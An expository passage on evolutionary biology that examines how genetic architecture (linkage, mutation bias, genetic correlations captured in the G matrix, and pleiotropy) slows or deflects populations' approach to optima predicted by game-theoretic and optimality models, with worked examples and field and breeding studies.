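The two models can nevertheless take the same population to different outcomes. In Osinga and Marshall's example, 25% of animals cooperate in both roles, 25% only in the first, 10% only in the second and 40% in neither. The single-locus model takes this population to universal cooperation. The two-locus model starts from the same allele frequencies, 50% and 35%, and ends in universal defection. If the alleles were combined at random, only 17.5% of animals would cooperate in both roles, not 25%. This excess, a form of linkage disequilibrium, helps the animals that always cooperate to earn the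 bonus with one another, but the two-locus model ignores it. Real pairs of loci fall between the two models, depending on how often recombination separates them.

Osinga and Marshall conclude that both models have the same stable outcomes and differ only in which one the population reaches. The formulas in their preprint imply a small exception. With the same payoffs, universal defection is stable in the single-locus model when r is below c/(b + d), or 0.22, but in the two-locus model it is stable up to c/b, or 0.25. At a relatedness of 0.23, a rare allele for cooperating in both roles can therefore invade defectors, because relatives who share it both cooperate and earn the bonus. A rare allele for cooperating in only one role can't invade, because the relative plays the other role and defects, so the pair never earns the bonus. This resembles Hellman and Edhan's result that a population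 can get stuck at a combination that no change at a single locus can improve.

### Which strategies does mutation produce?

The gambit also assumes that mutation produces every strategy, but some strategies may arise much more often than others. Van den Berg and Weissing (2015), in *The importance of mechanisms for the evolution of cooperation*, tested whether this matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the repeated snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, so cooperating is the best reply to a defector.

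They simulated populations animal by animal, with behaviour controlled in one of two ways. Either each genotype corresponded directly to one strategy, or the genes specified a simple neural network that produced the behaviour. They combined each method with two scenarios for the effects of mutations, giving four versions of each game. The same strategies were possible in all four versions, but the chance that mutation would produce a given strategy differed greatly from one version to another.

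According to the summary published with the data, a different ESS predominated in each version of the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each version had its own pattern of change over time. The average level of cooperation also depended strongly on the version. A lack of suitable variation can't explain these differences, because every version included every strategy.

An invented network, much simpler than theirs, illustrates how mutation can produce some strategies more often than others. Suppose an animal's strategy consists of one response to a partner that has just cooperated and another to a partner that has just defected. If a separate gene sets each response at random, tit-for-tat is one of four equally likely strategies. Suppose instead that the animal has two numbers, u and v, and cooperates after its partner cooperates if u + v is positive, and after its partner defects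 if v is positive. If mutation draws both numbers at random between −1 and 1, tit-for-tat appears one time in eight, while unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection each appear three times in eight.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma above, a cooperative population keeps defectors out only while more than 37% of its members play tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperators do as well as tit-for-tat players when there are no defectors, so their numbers can drift upwards until defectors can invade. A population will tend to reach that point sooner if its genetic system often produces unconditional cooperators.

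García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, examined the standard assumption in finite-population models that all mutations are equally likely. They replaced it with other plausible patterns, in which some mutations between strategies are less likely than others, and reran two well-known models. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the other was a game in which players can give up some of their own payoff to punish those who don't contribute to a shared resource. Both models produced less cooperation than before.

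## How do genetic correlations slow and deflect the response to selection?

The game models also leave out genetic correlations between traits. In many birds, the alleles that lengthen the wing also tend to add weight, so a population has trouble evolving both long wings and light bodies when that combination is best. Quantitative geneticists, who study traits influenced by many genes, predict the response to selection with an equation that extends the rule plant and animal breeders use for a single trait.

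### From one trait to several

The breeder's equation is

R = h²S

R is the change in the population mean from one generation to the next, h² is the heritability, and S is the selection differential, which is the mean of the parents (weighted by how many offspring each leaves) minus the mean of the whole population. If wings average 80 mm, the parents average 81 mm and the heritability is 0.3, the offspring will average 80.3 mm. The other 0.7 mm of the parents' advantage came from food, luck and other things they don't pass on.

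Heritability is the additive genetic variance V_A divided by the total variance V_P, so the same rule can be written as R = V_A × (S/V_P). S/V_P is the selection gradient, β, the slope of relative fitness against the trait. If V_P is 4 mm², β is 0.25 per mm, so each extra millimetre of wing adds offspring equal to 25% of the population average. With V_A at 1.2 mm², the response is 1.2 × 0.25, or 0.3 mm again.

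Russell Lande extended this to any number of traits in 1979:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ lists the change in the mean of each trait. G is a square table with the additive genetic variance of each trait on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. β lists the selection gradients, each measuring how fitness changes with one trait while the other traits stay the same. For two traits the equation becomes

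Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Each trait responds directly to selection on itself and indirectly to selection on the other. The covariance G₁₂ sets the size of the indirect response.

Lande's derivation assumes that many genes with additive effects contribute to each trait and that the inherited values follow a bell curve, whereas the gambit assumes a single haploid locus. Predictions over many generations also need G to stay roughly constant. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that the equation covers only the traits a researcher has measured, so selection on an unmeasured trait that shares genes with wing length will make the prediction for wings wrong. Estimates of the selection gradients can also be biased, because good feeding can raise both a trait and fertility, as it might for the great tits on rich territories. Researchers can instead estimate the genetic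 covariance between each trait and fitness directly. This method includes selection on unmeasured traits and avoids the bias from feeding, but it can't separate direct selection on a trait from selection on correlated traits.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical bird population, wing length and body mass, in suitably scaled units, each have a genetic variance of 1. Their genetic covariance is 0.9, so most alleles that lengthen the wing also add mass.

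If wing length and body mass each have a genetic variance of 1 and their genetic covariance is 0.9, selection for longer wings and lighter bodies, with β = (1, −1), changes wing length by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and mass by 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Without the covariance, the changes would be 1 and −1, in the same directions but ten times as large.

If selection against mass is half as strong, β = (1, −0.5), wing length changes by 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 and mass by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The birds get heavier although selection favours lighter ones, because selection for longer wings increases mass more than selection against mass reduces it. A biologist who saw only the rising mass might conclude that selection favoured heavy birds.

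Both results follow from how much genetic variation the population has in different directions. The variance is 1.9 along the direction in which wings and mass increase together, and 0.1 along the direction in which one increases while the other decreases. These variances are the eigenvalues of G, and the directions are its eigenvectors. The response points in exactly the same direction as selection only when selection acts along an eigenvector. The first eigenvector holds 95% of the variation here, and Dolph Schluter named it g_max, or the genetic line of least resistance, in 1996. Selection in any direction other than the two eigenvectors produces a response that bends towards g_max. With β = (1, −0.5), the response is 63 degrees off the direction of selection.

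A genetic correlation of 0.9 is extreme. With a correlation of 0.35, the eigenvalues would be 1.35 and 0.65, and the response to selection for long wings and light bodies would be 65% as fast as it would be with no correlation.

### A fixed optimum and a moving one

The gambit concerns where selection ends up, so the relevant case is stabilizing selection, which has an endpoint, unlike steady selection in one direction. Stabilizing selection favours individuals near an intermediate optimum, so the selection gradient shrinks as the population approaches it. In the standard model, the gradient is the distance to the optimum divided by a width term, which is larger when selection is weaker. Here the width term is 50.

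The population closes a fraction λ/50 of the remaining distance each generation in a direction with eigenvalue λ, which is 3.8% along g_max and 0.2% across it. The distance falls to about 37% of its starting value after 50/λ generations, or about 26 generations along g_max and 500 across it. For small birds that breed every year or two, 500 generations could take most of a thousand years.

The population approaches the optimum indirectly. Suppose the optimum suddenly moves to wings 10 units longer, with no change in the best mass. After 80 generations, the wings have grown by 5.5 units, and the birds, which started at the optimal mass, are 4 units too heavy. After 500 generations, the wings have grown by 8.2 units and the excess mass has fallen to 1.8. Both traits eventually reach the optimum, so an optimality model predicts the end point correctly, but it would be a poor guide to what a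 naturalist would find in the first few centuries.

As long as every eigenvalue is above zero, so that there is some variation in every direction, a genetic correlation delays arrival at a fixed optimum but doesn't prevent it. If the optimum instead moves by v units a generation along an eigenvector, the population falls behind until selection is strong enough to move it at the same speed, and the gap then stays at 50v/λ. With v = 0.01, the gap is 0.26 units along g_max and 5 units across it. If fitness falls off from the optimum in a bell curve, a gap of 5 units lowers mean fitness by 22%. Doubling the speed of the optimum doubles the gap and raises the loss to 63%, and the population could easily be dying out.

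The lag also shifts correlated traits away from their optimum, even when that optimum is constant. Suppose the best wing length rises by 0.01 units every generation and the best mass never changes. Eventually, wings stay 2.6 units too short and bodies stay 2.4 units too heavy. With no genetic covariance, wings would be 0.5 units too short and mass would be at its optimum.

This permanent lag is a failure of the gambit, because the population stays off the optimum for as long as the optimum moves. The calculations assume that G stays constant, but Jones, Bürger and colleagues (2012) note in a paper on moving optima that theory and data both show it changes over time.

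### Measuring how evolvable a population is

The population in the example responds quickly, slowly or in a direction other than the one selected, depending on the direction of selection. Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, proposed several measures that distinguish these cases. Each describes how a population with a given G would respond per unit of selection in a chosen direction.

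Evolvability, e, is the part of the response that lies in the direction of selection, per unit strength of selection. It equals β′Gβ/|β|², where β′Gβ is the sum over traits of each trait's gradient times its response, and |β| is the overall strength of selection. Respondability, r, is the total length of the response in any direction, again per unit strength of selection, and equals |Gβ|/|β|. The ratio e/r is the cosine of the angle between selection and response, so a smaller ratio means the response is deflected further from the direction of selection.

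Conditional evolvability, c, is the response in the direction of selection when stabilizing selection stops the population from moving any other way. Its formula is |β|²/(β′G⁻¹β), where G⁻¹ is the inverse of G. Autonomy, a, is c/e, the share of evolvability that remains under that restriction. For the invented birds the values are:

| Selection on (wing, mass) | Evolvability | Respondability | Conditional evolvability | Autonomy |
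|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.35 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

With no covariance, every entry would be 1. The second row probably shows the most common situation in nature, where selection acts to change one trait while others need to stay the same. Wings respond as fast as they would without the covariance if mass is free to increase, but less than a fifth as fast if mass has to stay constant.

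The last row shows that autonomy can be misleading as a measure of slowness. Selection along (1, −1) has the least variation of all to act on, yet autonomy is 1 because the response is entirely in that direction, leaving nothing for stabilizing selection to block.

Hansen and Houle also averaged these measures over random directions of selection. Average evolvability is the mean of the eigenvalues, which doesn't depend on the covariances. In the example it is 1 with or without the correlation, because the correlation raises evolvability along g_max as much as it lowers it across g_max. Genetic correlations therefore have no general tendency to slow evolution in the direction of selection, although the correlation in the example does lower average conditional evolvability, to 0.44. Whether correlations slow evolution in a given population depends on how selection lines up with G, which has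 to be measured.

### How much difference correlations make in real populations

Agrawal and Stinchcombe (2009), in *How much do genetic covariances alter the rate of adaptation?*, devised the most widely used test. They calculate how fast mean fitness should rise given the observed G, then repeat the calculation with all the covariances set to zero. The ratio of the first rate to the second, R, is below 1 when correlations slow adaptation and above 1 when they speed it up. This is not the R in the breeder's equation. For the invented birds, whose variances are both 1, R equals the evolvability in the table.

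An analysis of published data found no net tendency for genetic covariances to slow adaptation. Covariances strongly constrained adaptation in some cases, but cases of facilitation balanced these, and in many populations covariances made little or no difference. We would expect this if selection pointed in random directions relative to G. The data were of uneven quality and came from very different kinds of study, so the average could obscure a pattern.

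Teplitsky, Tarka and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies*, got a different result from a more uniform dataset. It covered ten wild populations of seven bird species, each with more than 12 years of records. They estimated G from pedigrees for wing length, leg (tarsus) length, bill length and body mass, and selection from the number of young each bird fledged per year. R averaged 0.72 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.85), so correlations cut the predicted rate of adaptation by an average of 28%. No population had an estimate above 1.

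The collared flycatchers of Gotland, in Sweden, are a real case like the worked example. Selection there favoured longer wings and lower mass, and the genetic correlation between the two is about 0.33. For these two traits alone, the published estimates imply that wings would lengthen by 0.013% a generation without the genetic covariance and by 0.0075% with it. The covariance also reduces the predicted loss of mass by a quarter. With all four traits included, R was 0.64.

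The average genetic correlation in the ten populations was only 0.35, but it mattered as much as it did because selection was badly aligned with the genetic variation. About 61% of the genetic variance lay along g_max, which in every population was a general body-size axis along which all four traits increased together. The direction of selection was almost at right angles to this axis, at estimated angles of 79 to 89 degrees. Evolvability in the direction of selection was therefore 1.7 times lower than in a random direction.

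The worked example suggests why this might be common. When the optimum jumps to longer wings with the same mass, selection starts out at 45 degrees to g_max. After 100 generations, the population has closed 98% of the distance along g_max but only 18% across it, and selection is at 88 degrees to g_max. A population that has been approaching a fixed optimum for some time will already have made the easy changes, so the remaining selection will tend to favor changes for which there is little genetic variation. For these birds, this explanation is a conjecture, and the data don't rule out others.

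There are reasons to be cautious about the 28%. Taken separately, only four of the ten populations had an R clearly below 1. The lowest estimate, 0.42 for the house sparrows of Lundy, had an interval from 0.20 to 1.2, and Teplitsky and colleagues found no significant selection in the red-billed gulls. The measure of fitness also left out survival. All four traits are aspects of size, and size may be unusual. Chevin (2012) cites a meta-analysis in which correlations often limited selection on body size but not on other traits. That analysis used phenotypic correlations, though, so applying its result to genetic correlations requires assuming Cheverud's conjecture.

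Low genetic variance, as well as genetic correlations, held these birds back. For the three length measurements, the variance was so low relative to the mean that a 10% change would take about 240 generations even if selection on the trait were as strong as selection on fitness itself.

### Correlations in a new climate

A sudden environmental change can turn selection in a new direction. In 2001, Julie Etterson and Ruth Shaw studied such a case in the partridge pea, an annual legume of the North American prairies. They grew plants from three populations, from Minnesota to Oklahoma, in field conditions that resembled the hotter, drier climate forecast for the northern part of the range.

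The populations had genetic variation for most of the traits under selection, so a trait-by-trait analysis would have predicted steady adaptation. But some genetic correlations between the traits opposed selection. For example, selection favoured plants with many thick leaves, but leaf number and thickness had a negative genetic correlation. Etterson and Shaw predicted that the plants would evolve much more slowly than the climate was expected to change, which would produce a permanent lag. Etterson (2004), in *Evolutionary Potential of Chamaecrista fasciculata in Relation to Climate Change. II*, then planted the same populations in each other's home sites. Heritabilities were generally lowest in the northern population, and seed production fell in hotter and drier conditions, so a lagging population might also shrink.

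The experiment exposed the plants to the new climate all at once, which Etterson acknowledged as a drawback in the Minnesota Daily's *U scientists publish global warming prairie plant research*. A geographer quoted in the same article put the climate scenario at the high end of the forecasts. A gradual change would give selection more time to act, and a milder one would reduce how fast the plants must evolve, but neither would remove the negative correlation.

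### Behaviour

Behavioural ecologists call a set of correlated behaviours, such as boldness and aggression, a behavioural syndrome. Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013), in *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, searched about 900 articles for G among behaviours and found 35 usable estimates from 15 studies. The animals included sticklebacks, great tits, crickets, dogs and garter snakes.

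They measured constraint with Hansen and Houle's autonomy, averaged over all directions of selection. Sampling error alone pushes this average below 1, so for each G they simulated 1,000 data sets with true covariances of zero and used them to correct the estimate. For one stickleback population, the correction raised the estimate from 0.455 to 0.485. Mean autonomy was 0.67, with a standard error of 0.08, which they describe as a 33% reduction in the ability to respond to selection. With only two behaviours of equal variance, a reduction that large would require a genetic correlation of a little over 0.7.

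For comparison, Dochtermann and Dingemanse converted the average correlations that an earlier review had reported for other kinds of trait. These gave reductions of 13% for body measurements and 18% for life-history traits such as fecundity. The comparison is rough because each of these figures comes from a single average correlation, while the behavioural figure comes from whole matrices. Dochtermann and Dingemanse conclude only that the constraint on behaviour is similar and potentially greater.

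This 33% is not comparable with the birds' 28%, because R and average autonomy measure different things. R is calculated from the selection a population actually experiences and lets every trait change. Average autonomy ignores actual selection and measures how much evolvability would remain, in a typical direction, if the population could not change in any other. A population with a strong syndrome might still adapt quickly if selection favoured bold, aggressive individuals or shy, docile ones. The behavioural result does show that a model of aggression alone, like the one that produced the hawk–dove ESS, may leave out other behaviours that will slow or deflect the approach to the ESS.

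### When correlations help

In the invented birds, selection for longer wings and heavier bodies, β = (1, 1), produces a response of 1.9 in each trait, almost double the response of uncorrelated traits. Martin, in *Covariance reaction norms*, gives a real example from red flour beetles, in which selection for drought resistance also raised heat resistance. Such a correlation would benefit a population whose climate is getting both hotter and drier. *Covariance reaction norms* also stresses that covariances can shift with the environment, so a correlation measured in one setting may not affect the response in another.

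Chevin worked out how genetic correlations should affect the average rate of adaptation. If selection is equally likely to act in any direction, correlations make no difference on average, as Hansen and Houle's result implies. If selection tends to push particular traits together, a genetic correlation between those traits speeds adaptation up. *Evolution of “invasion syndrome” in invasive goldenrod* used the R ratio to test whether genetic correlations had slowed adaptation in a plant that has spread outside its native range, and concluded that genetic trade-offs had not constrained its evolution. A constraint might have been expected, since a plant that puts more resources into leaves and chemical defences has fewer left for other things.

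Nearly all of these estimates are predictions that researchers made by putting measured values of G and β into Lande's equation, without observing what evolved. Experiments that tracked evolution give the equation some support. In *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, Mallard, Afonso and Teotónio (2023) measured G for body size and patterns of movement in the nematode *C. elegans* before the worms adapted to a new, salty environment. Walter and McGuigan (2023), in a commentary titled *Predicting the future*, write that the results suggest G can accurately predict adaptation over multiple generations. In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, the G of unselected field mustard plants correctly predicted the direction of most responses. Predictions from the G of plants already selected for height would have badly underestimated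 how much height could change, because selection had used up much of the variation.

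## What happens when one gene affects several traits?

The G matrix shows how strongly two traits vary together, but not whether the cause is pleiotropy (the same alleles affect both traits) or linkage disequilibrium (separate alleles tend to occur together). Either can produce the same covariance, but only covariance caused by pleiotropy reliably lasts.

If a locus has two alleles at frequencies p and q, and swapping one for the other adds a to the first trait and b to the second, then with random mating the locus contributes 2pqab to the genetic covariance. When both alleles are equally common, a gene that adds 1 to wing length and 1 to mass contributes 0.5, and one that adds 1 to wing length and subtracts 1 from mass contributes −0.5. If only these two genes affected the traits, the genetic correlation would be zero, even though both are pleiotropic.

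Linkage disequilibrium between two loci, D, is the frequency of eggs and sperm that carry a particular pair of alleles, minus the frequency expected by chance. Without selection, it shrinks every generation:

D after t generations = (1 − c)ᵗ × D at the start

Here c is the chance that recombination separates the two loci, which is one half if they are on different chromosomes. After nine generations, 0.2% of the original D remains when c is one half, and 91% remains when c is 0.01. Recombination can't separate the two effects of a single allele, so a correlation due to pleiotropy doesn't decay in this way.

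Jeffrey Conner used this difference to study wild radish, a weed whose flowers hold their pollen on stalks called filaments and whose petals form a tube. Filament length and tube length have a genetic correlation of 0.85. Conner, Karoly and colleagues (2011) reported in *Rapid Independent Trait Evolution despite a Strong Pleiotropic Genetic Correlation* that the correlation did not change over nine generations of random mating without selection in two large populations. That rules out linkage disequilibrium between distant loci as the cause, but not between loci so close that recombination hardly ever separates them.

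Other correlations have been less durable. *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria* describes an experiment on white campion, a plant with separate sexes, in which male and female flower size are genetically correlated. Earlier evidence had suggested that pleiotropy caused the correlation, yet selection almost eliminated it in one line within a few generations.

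### How many traits does a gene affect?

Geneticists can estimate how many traits a gene affects by disabling it, measuring as many traits as possible, and counting the ones that change by more than chance would explain. They can also cross two strains and look for stretches of chromosome associated with differences in several traits.

In 2010, Zhi Wang, Ben-Yang Liao and Jianzhi Zhang analysed large collections of yeast, nematode and mouse mutants and found that most genes appreciably affected only a small fraction of the traits. The effects were also modular, meaning that groups of genes tended to affect the same groups of traits. In a 2011 review of this and similar work, Günter Wagner and Jianzhi Zhang reported that the median gene affected between 1 and 9% of the traits measured.

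William Hill and Xu-Sheng Zhang objected in 2012 that these figures depend heavily on the statistical threshold. They found that models in which every gene affects every trait by varying amounts could produce results similar to the published ones. Suppose a gene affects all of 100 traits, and its true effects are typically about as large as the measurement error. A test that accepts a one in twenty risk of a false positive would detect an effect on about 17 of the traits, but only about 2 if the accepted risk were one in a thousand.

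Human genetic data suggest wider pleiotropy. In 2019, Kyoko Watanabe and colleagues compared studies of 558 human traits and found that regions associated with at least one trait covered more than half of the genome. About 90% of these regions overlapped with regions for other traits. But a region can contain many genes, so an overlap may reflect neighbouring genes that affect different traits.

Research on flowers supports the modular picture. In monkeyflowers, *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* reports that loci typically had significant effects on two or three traits. Loci that affected one flower measurement tended to affect others, but not the day of flowering. A 2026 study of thale cress, *Local Trade‐Offs Shape Flower Size Evolution Across Arabidopsis thaliana Distribution*, attributes most of the variation in flower size to mutations with little pleiotropy.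 Petal, sepal and stamen sizes were correlated with one another, but not with any of 107 other previously recorded traits. Hill and Zhang's objection applies here too, since weak effects can escape detection.

### Fisher's geometric model

The extent of pleiotropy matters because a mutation that improves one trait may harm others. Ronald Fisher modeled this problem geometrically in 1930. An organism's n traits are its coordinates in n-dimensional space, and the best combination of traits, the optimum, is a point at distance d from the organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction and is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

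Let u be the fraction of the mutation's movement that is directly towards the optimum. It ranges from −1, for a move directly away, to 1. The squared distance to the optimum after the mutation is

d² − 2dru + r²

This is smaller than d² when u is greater than r/2d. With r = 0.2 and d = 1, more than a tenth of the movement has to be toward the optimum.

When there are many traits, a random movement is spread across all of them, and very little of it is likely to be towards the optimum. The values of u approximately follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the chance that a mutation is beneficial is

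P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For an organism with 25 traits, the required 0.1 is half a standard deviation, and P is about 0.31. With 100 traits, it is a full standard deviation, and P is about 0.16. Very small mutations have an almost even chance of being beneficial, however many traits there are.

### The cost of complexity

In 2000, Allen Orr calculated how fast fitness should rise in Fisher's model. He found that as the number of traits, n, increases, the rate falls at least as fast as 1/n. This decline, which he called the cost of complexity, is steeper than Fisher's formula alone suggests.

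In the example, if fitness falls off from the optimum in a bell curve, the organism with 100 traits gets about half as many beneficial mutations as the one with 25, and the average beneficial mutation is only 41% as advantageous. A mutation with a smaller advantage raises fitness by less if it spreads. It is also more likely to disappear by chance while it is still rare, because its odds of surviving are roughly proportional to its advantage. Together, these effects make the organism with 100 traits gain fitness about 11 times more slowly.

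Fisher and Orr assumed that every mutation can affect every trait. Suppose instead that the 100 traits form four groups of 25, and that each mutation affects only one group. If only one group is away from its optimum, three quarters of mutations disturb traits that are already at their optimum, so the share of beneficial mutations falls from 16% to 8%. But mutations in the group that is off its optimum no longer disturb the other 75 traits, so the beneficial ones help more, and fitness rises 2.8 times faster than without the grouping. If the same total distance from the optimum is spread evenly over all four groups, the grouping makes no difference.

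Modular pleiotropy therefore reduces the cost of complexity most when a new environment favors changes in a few related traits. Wang, Liao and Zhang found that genes affecting more traits also had larger effects on each trait, which also reduces this cost. Given this pattern, they calculated that organisms of intermediate complexity should adapt fastest. Both arguments rely on the estimates of pleiotropy that Hill and Zhang dispute.

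Even in Orr's calculation, pleiotropy slows a population's approach to the optimum but doesn't move the optimum. A behavioural ecologist can still get the wrong answer over the length of a field study, as in the case of the dark sheep of St Kilda.

### Dark sheep on St Kilda

About three-quarters of Soay sheep have dark coats, and the rest have light ones. The dark sheep's share of the population fell between 1985 and 2005, even though dark sheep are larger on average, size is heritable, and larger sheep tend to have higher fitness. Those three facts alone would lead a biologist to expect their share to rise.

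Jacob Gratten and colleagues offered a genetic explanation in 2008. As *Genetics of the phenotypic evolution in sheep* describes, coat colour depends on a single DNA letter in the gene TYRP1. Sheep with two copies of the T version are light, and sheep with at least one G are dark. GG and GT sheep look the same, but GG sheep have lower fitness. Gratten and colleagues found that GG sheep also have lower fitness than light sheep, despite being larger.

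TYRP1 appears to lie close to other loci that affect size and fitness, so a lamb that inherits the G version usually also inherits neighbouring alleles that increase its size but reduce its fitness. Lambs with two copies of this stretch of chromosome are harmed most. The explanation is therefore close linkage rather than strict pleiotropy, although over a few decades the two would have almost the same effect.

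With three dark sheep to every light one and random mating, the G and T versions are equally common, and a third of dark sheep are GG. If GG sheep left 10% fewer descendants than the others (an invented figure), the share of dark sheep would fall from 75% to 73.7% in one generation. An observer who saw only the sheep's colour and size could not tell which dark sheep caused the fall.

Gini and Hager cite this as a case where the phenotypic gambit makes the wrong prediction. The gambit assigns one payoff to each phenotype, but here the payoff of a dark coat depends on the genotype that produces it.

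Shane Maloney, Andrea Fuller and Duncan Mitchell proposed in 2009 that dark sheep had declined because the islands warmed over the same period. A dark coat saves energy by absorbing more sunlight, but it saves less in a milder climate. They argued that the genetic explanation accounts for why dark sheep did not increase, but not for why they declined. That objection seems too strong, since the G version should decline if GG sheep are less fit than both other types. But warming may have added to the decline.

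### Selecting against a correlation

It is hard to know which traits selection is acting on in the field, but in an experiment researchers can choose which animals or plants breed, and so select on two correlated traits in opposite directions.

#### Butterfly eyespots

The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has rows of eyespots on its wings, each with a white centre, a black disc and a gold ring. Selection on one eyespot also changes the others, so biologists asked whether a wing could evolve one large eyespot and one small one. Beldade, Koops and Brakefield (2002), in *Modularity, individuality, and evo-devo in butterfly wings*, examined this question in a pair of forewing eyespots. Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, then compared size with colour (the proportion of black to gold) in a hindwing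 pair.

Both experiments started from the same laboratory stock and ran for ten generations. In each generation, the researchers measured up to about 200 females per line and bred from the 35 to 40 most extreme. Some lines selected both eyespots in the same direction, such as two large eyespots, and others selected them in opposite directions. Each regime had two replicate lines. The response rates below are averages across lines of the change in an eyespot divided by the total selection applied to it:

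| | Eyespot size | Eyespot colour |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation between the two eyespots | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Genetic correlation (± standard error) | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.15 |
| Response rate, same direction | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Response rate, opposite directions | 0.31 | 0.02 |

Eyespot size evolved about as easily in opposite directions as in the same direction, and selection produced combinations of large and small eyespots that were absent from the starting population. Colour hardly responded to selection in opposite directions, and no butterflies appeared outside the original colour range.

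Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to how eyespots develop. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a chemical signal, and a stronger signal makes a larger eyespot. Each centre can change independently of the others. Colour depends on how much of the signal the surrounding cells need before they turn black or gold, and this threshold seems to be the same across a large part of the wing. To test this, the researchers pierced the developing wing where there is normally no eyespot, which causes one to form. The new eyespot was golder in lines they had selected for golder eyespots than in lines selected for blacker ones.

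They also argue that the correlations alone would not have predicted such different outcomes, but that claim is less secure. If the two eyespots have equal variances, the correlations in the table imply that the response in opposite directions should be 84% of the response in the same direction for size, and 47% for colour. The actual figures were 96% and 17%. A true genetic correlation of 0.87 for colour, only 1.3 standard errors above the estimate, would explain the whole shortfall. The developmental account may well explain why the colours are so tightly correlated, but the experiment doesn't show that G was insufficient to predict the responses.

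The limit on colour is not permanent. Brattstrom et al. (2020) surveyed eyespots across the butterfly group that includes *Bicyclus* and found one genus, *Heteropsis*, in which eyespots on the same wing had evolved different colours. In that genus, different regions of the wing respond differently to the signal.

#### Radish flowers

Wild radish is a stricter test, because the correlation between its filament and tube lengths is high (0.85) and precisely estimated. Conner and colleagues selected on the difference between the two lengths, which determines how far the pollen-bearing anthers stick out of the flower. They bred two lines for anthers that stuck out further, two for anthers that sat deeper in the tube, and two at random. Each line had 12 families, and in the selected lines the most extreme plant in each family became a parent. One set of lines ran for eight generations and the other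 for nine.

The high and low lines ended up 1.8 mm apart in the first set and 3.1 mm apart in the second, in flowers with tubes about 10 mm long. The 3.1 mm gap was 5.8 times the standard deviation of the starting population. Although the filaments and tubes had evolved in opposite directions, the genetic correlation between them was no weaker overall than before.

The correlation still slowed the response. From the measured variances, Conner and colleagues estimated that the two lengths would have evolved about five times faster without the genetic covariance, and 11 times faster if selection had pushed them in the same direction. But at the rate in the second set, wild radish would need only 36 generations, or 36 years, to match the species in their survey whose anthers protrude the most. They therefore doubt that the constraint has much evolutionary importance.

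The correlation may itself be an adaptation. Conner, Mills and colleagues extended the selection to 11 generations in *Artificial selection on anther exsertion in wild radish, Raphanus raphanistrum* (2014), and they suggest that small bees maintain the correlation. These bees remove the most pollen when the anthers sit near the opening of the tube, so plants do best when the two lengths match.

*Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass* reports a similar result in mice. Selection produced longer shinbones relative to body mass quite rapidly, although the correlation between the two traits slowed the change.

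#### Fly wings

In fruit flies and their relatives, the length of a wing vein increases with wing size at almost the same rate in 111 species, whose lineages began to separate at least 50 million years ago. This rate is the slope of the allometry, the relationship between the size of a part and the size of the whole. Geir Bolstad and colleagues bred flies for steeper or shallower slopes, using 58,046 flies, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Searching for answers to a century old biological question* (2015).

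After 26 generations, the slopes had reached the outer range of those found among the 111 species. When the researchers stopped selecting, the slopes returned to normal within 15 generations. Recombination explained only a small part of the reversal. Natural selection on wing shape was an unlikely cause, because other lines, bred for longer or shorter veins at every wing size, had more unusual wings and did not revert. Bolstad and colleagues suggest that the alleles that changed the slope also harmed other, unidentified traits, so natural selection removed them once artificial selection stopped.

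The evidence that the slope changed is also open to question. Dreyer et al. (2016) point out that the new slopes did not hold across the full range of body sizes that flies reach on different amounts of food. They note that only two other experiments had selected directly on the slope of such a relationship, and that one produced no response and the other a weak one. In all three experiments, responses varied considerably between replicate lines.

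### Why some correlations broke and others held

The size of the genetic correlation does not explain why these cases differ. The estimate was 0.85 for the radish, which responded rapidly, but only 0.68 for eyespot colour, which hardly responded. The heritability of the difference between the two traits matters more. In the radish, the published variances and covariance give the difference between filament and tube length a genetic variance of 0.23 mm². The total variance of that difference was about 0.28 mm², so its heritability was roughly 80%. This figure is approximate because the two variances come from plants grown at different times. For eyespot colour, Allen and colleagues suggest that differences between eyespots on the same wing may be mostly accidents of development, which are not inherited.

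Heritable variation lets a population respond to selection, but the response may not last. The fly lines had enough variation to change their slopes, but later lost those changes. A breeder selects parents for one trait and can ignore moderate harm to the rest of the animal, whereas natural selection acts on every effect of an allele. Breeding experiments therefore tend to underestimate how much pleiotropy limits evolution in the wild.

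These experiments also involved traits that tend to increase together, such as two lengths or two eyespots. Conner and colleagues note that traits competing for the same limited resources might be harder to separate, and that researchers have rarely tested such pairs. They cite one exception, in which researchers selected field mustard for earlier flowering at a greater height. The plants responded, but the experiment lasted only one generation and the gain in height was modest.

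## Are there directions in which a population cannot evolve at all?

Conner and colleagues could breed radishes whose anthers stuck out further because plants differed heritably in the gap between filament and tube length. Without additive genetic variance in that gap, selection could not have changed it. But almost every individual trait that biologists test is heritable. Blows and Hoffmann (2005), in *A Reassessment of Genetic Limits to Evolutionary Change*, mention a suggestion that testing for genetic variance has little biological relevance because researchers can assume the variance exists.

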